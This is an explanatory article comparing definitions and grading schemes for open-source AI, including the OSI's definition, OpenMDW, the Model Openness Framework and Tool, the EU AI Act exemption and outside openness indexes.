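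Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux whose guidelines were the basis for the OSI's original definition, considered a similar rule. Under the proposal, a model released without its original training data or training program would not have met those guidelines. The proposer dropped it in May 2025, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was not ready to vote.

The OSI rejects the analogy. A programmer writes source code line by line, while a model's behaviour comes from training, often unpredictably, and even its creators may struggle to repeat the process. The volunteers who studied AI systems for the OSI concluded that the training and data-processing code mattered more than access to the data for modifying a model.

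The OSI's legal argument is stronger. European copyright law allows some training on protected works but not republishing them. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to publication. A work can be in the public domain in one country and protected in another, and Italy claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*. If open-source AI required fully public data, the OSI argues, it would shrink to a niche while closed developers trained on everything else. Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, told the Open Source Initiative (2024) that insisting on a standard no model builder would meet could backfire.

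Whether a developer needs a model's original training data depends on what they want to change. To adapt a model to legal documents, they usually start from the existing weights and train them further on new examples, without needing the original data. But to remove a poisoned or unlawful source and retrain, they need to know exactly what was in the data and have the rest of it. The OSI answers that they could retrain on the public part alone, but the resulting model might be much worse.

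Thierry Carrez, vice chair of the OSI, doubted that retraining was a practical goal if only a handful of companies and governments could afford it. A reader replied under Brockmeier's article that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that these are the models people learn from when they study how training works. The cost of retraining doesn't matter to someone who only wants to search the data. For that person, even a very good description of the data is a poor substitute, because they have to trust the developer's account of what was filtered out.

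The G7's rule seems a reasonable compromise. It makes releasing data the default and accepts information about the data instead only where sharing is impossible, whereas the OSAID lets developers withhold data without showing that they had to. The OSI may yet move in this direction. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (November 2026) reports on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

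### Licences that forbid some uses

Some developers want to publish their weights but ban certain uses, such as surveillance or medical advice. Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and others developed the best-known licences of this kind, the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). They argue that a developer can foresee some of the harm a model might do, and that a licence gives the developer a legal means of objecting to it. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. If an unrestricted licence were the only choice, some cautious developers might release nothing. The Open Source Initiative heard this view while drafting its definition, in a talk by Contractor, McDuff and two others on whether such licences should count as open source.

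The OSI decided against allowing use restrictions in the OSAID, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. It treats responsible use as a separate matter for governments and others to address. Chestek considered commercial limits an even simpler case, because a system that has one can be ruled out without examining its data information. Jordan Maris, the OSI's EU policy analyst, objected to models advertised as open source that limit the number of users or commercial applications, because lawmakers give open source special treatment on the assumption that anyone can build on it.

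A restriction also affects honest users most, because a criminal will ignore the licence while a hospital's lawyers may spend weeks deciding whether a diagnostic tool counts as "medical advice". But a ban gives the developer grounds to sue a company that openly breaks it, which an open licence would not. The MOF, the OSAID and the G7 all exclude such licences from their open categories, so the dispute here is mainly with developers who use these licences and still call their models "open source".

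### What depends on the answer in European law

The definition of open source has legal consequences under the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if they also make public the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

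The Act left it unclear which licences qualify. *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) listed this question among the main problems for open AI. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission interpreted the Act as requiring a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model without payment. Under that interpretation, licences for research or non-commercial use only don't qualify, nor do those that ban redistribution, cap the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for some uses.

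The Commission agrees with the OSI on commercial limits but asks for much less on data. The exemption requires neither the training data nor the OSAID's data information, only the public summary that every developer must publish. A model can therefore be free and open source under the Act and still fail the OSI's definition. What the exemption requires developers to release is closest to the MOF's Class III, but a Class III badge has no legal force, and a developer would still have to check the licence against the guidelines.

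### OpenMDW, clause by clause

The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) as a single licence to replace the MOF's separate ones. Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft collaborated on it, according to Hugging Face's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*. Version 1.0 came out in 2025 and version 1.1 on 28 May 2026. The licence is under a page long, and *For Approval* reproduces it in full.

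The licence covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more models, including their architecture and weights, and any related data, documents and software that the developer provides under the licence. Anything in the package under another licence keeps that licence.

Anyone may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", free of charge. The grant expressly covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets. The MIT licence uses similar wording but does not list these rights individually.

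People who pass on any part of the materials must include the licence and the applicable copyright and origin notices. Unlike Apache 2.0, the licence doesn't require them to list their changes. It also doesn't require them to release their own versions on the same terms.

Anyone who sues claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. Version 1.0 applied this only to patent claims.

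Unlike some commercial developers' terms, the licence does not restrict how people use the text, images or other outputs they generate with the model.

Under OpenMDW, the developer guarantees nothing, including that they own what they are licensing. Users are responsible for clearing other people's rights. A dataset containing other people's copyrighted books could be released under OpenMDW, but this would not give anyone permission to copy the books.

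The clause on lawsuits caused the most trouble when the Linux Foundation asked the OSI to approve version 1.1 of the licence in August 2026. Richard Fontana of Red Hat objected in *For Approval* that he knew of no approved licence with a similar clause. Many open-source programmers believe that AI companies have misused their work. Under the clause, a programmer who sued a developer because its model reproduced her code would lose her right to use the model and any software that came with it.

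Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation replied in *For Approval* that she could still negotiate, sue, collect damages and seek an order halting distribution, and would lose only her own licence to the materials she called unlawful. He also found an approved licence, the little-known OCLC Research Public License 2.0, that ends if the user sues over any intellectual property. He argued that an exception for suits brought in good faith would not work because every plaintiff claims good faith.

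Dolan is right that the penalty is limited, but for a publisher whose products run on the model, losing the licence could be a strong reason not to sue. On 29 August Chestek suggested in *For Approval* that the OSI consider version 1.0 instead and leave the copyright question until the law on training was more settled.

The MOF requires OSI-approved licences for code, including the architecture, and the OSI has not approved OpenMDW. On a literal reading, a release entirely under OpenMDW therefore can't reach any class, even though LF AI & Data presents the licence as a way to simplify this kind of release.

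OpenMDW doesn't require anyone to release more, either. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* states that the licence applies only to what the developer distributes. A company can release its weights and architecture under OpenMDW, keep its training code and data secret, and still comply fully. The licence therefore covers what people may do with the parts they have, but a user still needs something like the MOF to find out which parts are missing.

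By late August 2026, 12 publishers had used OpenMDW for 48 models or groups of models, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), on the licence's own website. The count leaves out copies and conversions by third parties. NVIDIA published 30 of the 48, including language, robotics and weather models. Others came from the American start-ups Arcee AI and Poolside and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. ByteDance used version 1.0 for its Seed-X translation models. Hugging Face's article names four companies as collaborators, but only one of them, IBM, is among the adopters that Dolan listed for the OSI.

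### The Linux Foundation's case for open models

Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, promotes open models mainly on commercial grounds. When NVIDIA adopted OpenMDW, he said in the Linux Foundation announcement that the licence gives organisations greater confidence to build and deploy AI in the open. Earlier, at a 2024 press briefing, he listed areas where open source could help generative AI. ITPro's *The future of generative AI lies in open source* (2024), which covered the briefing, gave Mistral's and Meta's models as examples of open source, although the OSI's volunteers judged that neither Mixtral nor Llama 2 qualified.

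The Linux Foundation's economic research supports Zemlin's case, but the research has some weaknesses. Meta paid for *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, which the foundation published in May 2025. In its best-known result, two-thirds of the organisations surveyed said that open-source AI was cheaper to deploy than proprietary AI. This measures what managers believe, and nobody checked it against the organisations' accounts. Meta also had an interest in the result, since it was then promoting Llama as open source under a licence that the MOF's creators had criticised.

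Frank Nagle, the Linux Foundation's advising chief economist, and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech produced a more careful estimate in November 2025. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, and found that closed models handled about 80% of the traffic despite costing six times as much on average. They then looked for cases where an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks than the closed one people had chosen. They scaled up the savings from switching in those cases to the whole market and estimated a total of $24.8 billion for 2025.

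That figure depends on the assumptions that OpenRouter's customers resemble other buyers and that benchmark scores measure what buyers care about. A bank might pay more for a closed model to get security guarantees or to avoid retesting its software. "Open" in this study means that people can download the weights, so the estimated saving would not require any developer to publish training data.

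## How released models have been graded, 2024 to 2026

Developers apply the MOF through the Model Openness Tool (MOT), a website with a form for grading a model and a public registry of results. LF AI & Data released a beta version in June 2024 at the AI_dev Europe conference in Paris. Users of the beta answered 16 questions about a model's components and received a class for the model. In early 2025 people could still submit a model on the website, though they could edit only the records they had created. By May 2026 each record was a text file on GitHub, where anyone could propose to add a model or correct an existing record.

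### From the form to the badge

The user first enters the model's name, producer and type. Next come the licences: one for the whole release, and separate defaults for code, data and documents. The user then marks which components the developer has released, and enters a component's own licence if it differs from the default. LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool*, the project's documentation, gives the order in which the tool looks for a component's licence:

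1. The licence entered for that component.
2. The default for its type (code, data or documents).
3. The licence for the whole release.
4. If there is none of these, the component has no licence and does not count as open.

The tool passes any open licence, but gives a warning if the licence was written for a different type of material. If a developer enters Apache 2.0 for the whole release and CC-BY-4.0 for documents, the model card passes under CC-BY-4.0. The developer has entered no licence for the weights or for data in general, so the tool applies Apache 2.0 to the weights and warns that it is a software licence.

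The defaults save typing but make it easy to enter the wrong licence. In September 2025 Osborne listed Google's Gemma among both the open and the restrictive releases, because Google had put an open licence on the code and its own usage policy on the weights. Someone who entered Apache 2.0 for all of Gemma would get a better result than the model deserved.

The documentation also omits the MOF's exception for training data, which may have any licence or none, despite listing several other special cases (for example, a research paper can replace the technical report). If the tool follows the written steps exactly, a model with unlicensed training data can't reach Class I, although the MOF allows it.

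The results page shows which components have a valid licence, which have an invalid one and which the developer has not released. This is more useful than the MOF.JSON file, which omits both restricted and missing components. A researcher who only wants to read the training code can see from the page that it exists, even if its licence bans commercial use and the model has no class.

Users can change their answers and try again as often as they like. When they are satisfied, the tool writes the model's file and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the registry's maintainers can accept or reject. Once the model is in the registry, its page supplies a badge, linked to the record, for the developer to display. Someone who disputes a grade can edit the record and open another pull request. *The Model Openness Framework* also expects people to complain to whoever hosts the model.

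One LF AI & Data post about the tool describes a scale from 1 (closed) to 3 (fully open), but in the framework Class I is the most open and Class III the least. A reader who relied on that post would think a Class I badge meant the model was closed.

### Which models have qualified

Many of the models in the registry don't reach even Class III. Le Hors discussed the tool at Open Source Summit North America in May 2026, in a talk that Joe Brockmeier reported for LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. Le Hors blamed much of the problem on licences. Some cap the number of users and others forbid military use, yet many people assume they can do whatever they want with anything they find on Hugging Face. *The Model Openness Framework* cites a count in which 64.67% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence, and a model without a licence can't have a class.

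Aquila-VL-2B, a small model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that answers questions about images, was the first to reach Class I. According to the LWN report, it failed at first, and the academy reworked the release until it qualified. The final release, whose grade LF AI & Data announced, included the weights, the training code and Infinity-MM, a dataset of tens of millions of examples that pair images with instructions. This is the best evidence that the MOF can change what a developer publishes, though it is only one case.

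The grade is generous, however, because the academy built Aquila-VL-2B on two existing models. Its Hugging Face page lists them as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, and SigLIP, an image model from Google. Neither company has published its model's training data. Someone can therefore search everything the academy added, but not the text from which the model first learned language.

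The MOF's definition of datasets includes those used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. On a strict reading, Aquila-VL-2B should have missed Class I. LF AI & Data seems to have counted only the data that the academy used itself. This rule is defensible because few small developers can afford to train a model from scratch, but it means a Class I rating doesn't guarantee the "end-to-end" audit that the class is supposed to allow.

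Pythia-1B has no such problem, because the research group EleutherAI trained it from scratch. A request on Hugging Face to add the Class I badge to its page was still waiting for approval in December 2025. Both models are tiny by current standards. The registry's form has a field for whether the developer built the model on top of another one, which is worth checking before relying on a Class I badge.

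### Self-reported grades

The MOT is open to criticism because the person filling in the form often wants a good grade. LF AI & Data promised "diligent verification" in a post, but only the community checks submissions.

The reply is that a public record lets people find false claims. Each entry lists the components and their licences, usually with a link, so a sceptic can check whether the file is there. GitHub also records every change and the account that made it. This makes the claims much easier to check than those in a vague press release about "open AI".

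This reply is convincing for simple claims, such as whether the weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, but weaker for the claims that matter most in the higher classes. If a developer quietly removed a tenth of the training data before publishing it, or released tidied training code that it had never used, an outsider would have trouble noticing without repeating the training. The community can therefore check a Class III grade fairly well but still has to trust the developer for a Class I grade.

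The tool checks which licence is attached to a component, but not whether the publisher had the right to attach it. Le Hors described people who download a model, train it slightly further and republish it under a different licence. He compared this to taking software under the GPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same terms, and reissuing it under the Apache licence. Such a model could pass every step and still expose its users to a lawsuit from the original developer.

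There are too many models to check by hand. Osborne put the number uploaded to Hugging Face at about 5,000 a day. People have tried using language models to fill in the registry's entries, with little success as of May 2026. Newer language models might do better, but until they do, most released models will have no entry.

### Two indexes that outsiders score

The European Open Source AI Index avoids the conflict of interest by having researchers do the scoring. Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld, who study language and technology in the Netherlands, began with a table of chatbots in July 2023 and turned it into the index in February 2025. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) argue that openness is "gradient", because some systems are more open than others, and "composite", because it has several parts. They compare it to press freedom, which no single instrument can measure. Their index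 covers 15 features in three groups: availability, documentation and access.

The European Open Source AI Index treats models built on other models more carefully than the MOT does. It has separate entries for the base model's data and for the data behind the version people use, so a developer can't get full credit for releasing only the second. Its criterion for each is whether the data sources are "comprehensively documented and made available", though two careful people might disagree about what counts as comprehensive.

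On 27 August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index had 123 entries. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, came first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. Long stretches of the list are in reverse alphabetical order, presumably because those models tie, so a difference of a few places means little.

The ranking mostly agrees with the OSI's 2024 trial of its definition. Of the five model families that passed, OLMo ranked 4th, Amber 7th, Pythia 8th and T5 21st, though the OLMo entry is for a newer version. The fifth, Crystal, is from the same developer as Amber but ranked 111th. This gap is a reason to check the evidence for each feature before relying on the rank.

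Proton's assistant Lumo came last. Proton advertised Lumo's code as fully open source and claimed to use open-source language models, but Dingemanse (2025) found that Proton didn't say which ones. A company in Proton's position has no reason to fill in the MOT's form, but an index run by outsiders can still grade its product.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, whether or not they release anything. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models score each company on a set of indicators, each covering one kind of information, and combine the points. In the December 2025 edition, companies again tended to score poorly on training data. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

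Some of those six have published weights for other models, so a company's open releases are a poor guide to what it discloses about the rest of its work. Conversely, a company could earn points from Stanford by describing its training data in detail, but it would get no class under the MOF if it kept the weights private.

| | Model Openness Tool | European Open Source AI Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
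|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | Anyone, often the developer | Academic researchers, with suggestions from the public | Academic researchers |
| What they score | One model's components and their licences | 15 features of a model, including its base model's data | A company's disclosures |
| How results combine | Every required component must pass | Features add up to a ranking | Indicators add up to a score |
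| Effect of a restrictive licence on the weights | No class | A lower score on one feature | Not decisive |

### Why BLOOM fails one test and nearly tops another

BigScience, an international group of volunteer researchers, released the large language model BLOOM in 2022 under a Responsible AI Licence that forbids certain uses. The MOF's creators therefore call BLOOM source-available, unlike GPT-J, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. BLOOM can't qualify for an MOF class under its licence, however much BigScience publishes about it.

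Dingemanse and Liesenfeld rank BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained further to follow instructions, third out of 123. They know about the licence, but it is only one of the 15 features in their index. If all 15 counted equally, a model that failed only on its licence would still score 14 out of 15, or 93%, whereas under the MOF it would get no credit for the other features.

The opposite disagreement arises with Mistral Large 3, which Mistral released in December 2025 under Apache 2.0 but without its training data. Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of openwashing, and the model ranked 96th in August 2026. Unlike BLOOM, however, it could reach Class III with the right documents, because its weights pass the MOF's licence test.

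Anyone can run Mistral's weights on new test questions and score the answers, so Liesenfeld goes too far in arguing that without documented data, "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible". But without that documentation, testers can't rule out that a model scored well on an old benchmark because the answers were in its training data.

Which result is more useful depends on the reader. The European index suits someone studying how training shapes a model, and BLOOM is a much better subject for that than Mistral Large 3. But a hospital that picked BLOOMZ for its high rank could find that the licence forbids its planned use. The simplest remedy is to use the index to find candidates and then read their licences.

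### The Responsible Generative AI Framework

The MOF doesn't grade safety or bias. The Generative AI Commons covers them in a separate document, the Responsible Generative AI Framework (RGAF), which it published in March 2025. Le Hors described it as help for people who build or use systems based on open-source generative AI. It has nine dimensions. A system should be:

- human-centred and aligned
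- accessible and inclusive
- robust, reliable and safe
- transparent and explainable
- accountable and rectifiable
- private and secure
- compliant and controllable
- ethical and fair
- environmentally sustainable

Most of the Trusted AI Committee's eight principles from 2021 reappear here. Accessibility, human control and environmental impact are new headings, and reproducibility no longer has one, perhaps because the MOF already covers it.

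Developers have to do more to follow the RGAF than to meet the MOF, but the RGAF is less precise about what that involves. Class II of the MOF requires developers to publish the inference code, and whether they have done so is a yes-or-no question. Making a system "rectifiable" under the RGAF means giving people some way to get a wrong or harmful result corrected, and how much is enough depends on whether the system recommends films or screens job applicants. The RGAF is guidance, with no classes like the MOF's, and developers don't lose a badge if they ignore it.

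Some of the dimensions also conflict with openness. Publishing all the training data improves transparency but may expose personal information that the privacy dimension is meant to protect. Control is even harder to reconcile with openness because, as *The Model Openness Framework* acknowledges, a developer can't monitor what people do with downloaded weights. Whoever deploys an open-weight model does most of the work of controlling it, so it makes sense that the RGAF addresses deployers as well as developers.

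The Generative AI Commons has been trying to make the dimensions more concrete by mapping them to tools and rules that companies already use. One mapping covers TrustyAI, Red Hat's open toolkit for testing and monitoring models, and another covers the AI governance framework from FINOS, the Linux Foundation's body for financial software. A bank that already follows the FINOS framework could use the mapping to see which of the nine dimensions it has covered. The group is also contributing to ISO 42003, a handbook to accompany ISO 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The handbook may eventually matter more than the mappings, because companies can be certified against ISO 42001 and customers can demand that certification.

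In May 2026 the group was considering a revision of the RGAF for AI agents. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent with access to a company's email or payments may have acted on a mistake before anyone reads it. An agent's safety therefore depends heavily on what permissions it has and who can stop it. Those are settings in the software around the model, and a developer could publish every component on the MOF's list without documenting any of them.
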